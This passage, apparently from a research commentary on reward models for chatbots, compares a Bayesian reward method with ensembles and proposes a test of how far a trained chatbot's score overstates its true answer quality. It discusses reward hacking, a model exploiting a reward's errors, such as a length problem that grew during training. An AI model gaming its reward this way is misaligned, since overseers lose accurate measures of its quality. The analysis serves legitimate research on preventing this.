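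Qiao and colleagues' method also cut the average squared error from overestimates by 24 per cent. That should make the reward harder to exploit, but choosing among 16 answers exploits a reward's errors far less than reinforcement learning does. PARED's length problem, for instance, developed over 1,250 training steps. A direct test would train one chatbot on a Bayesian reward and another on an ensemble that uses the same amount of compute, then compare how much each chatbot's score overstates the true quality of its answers.
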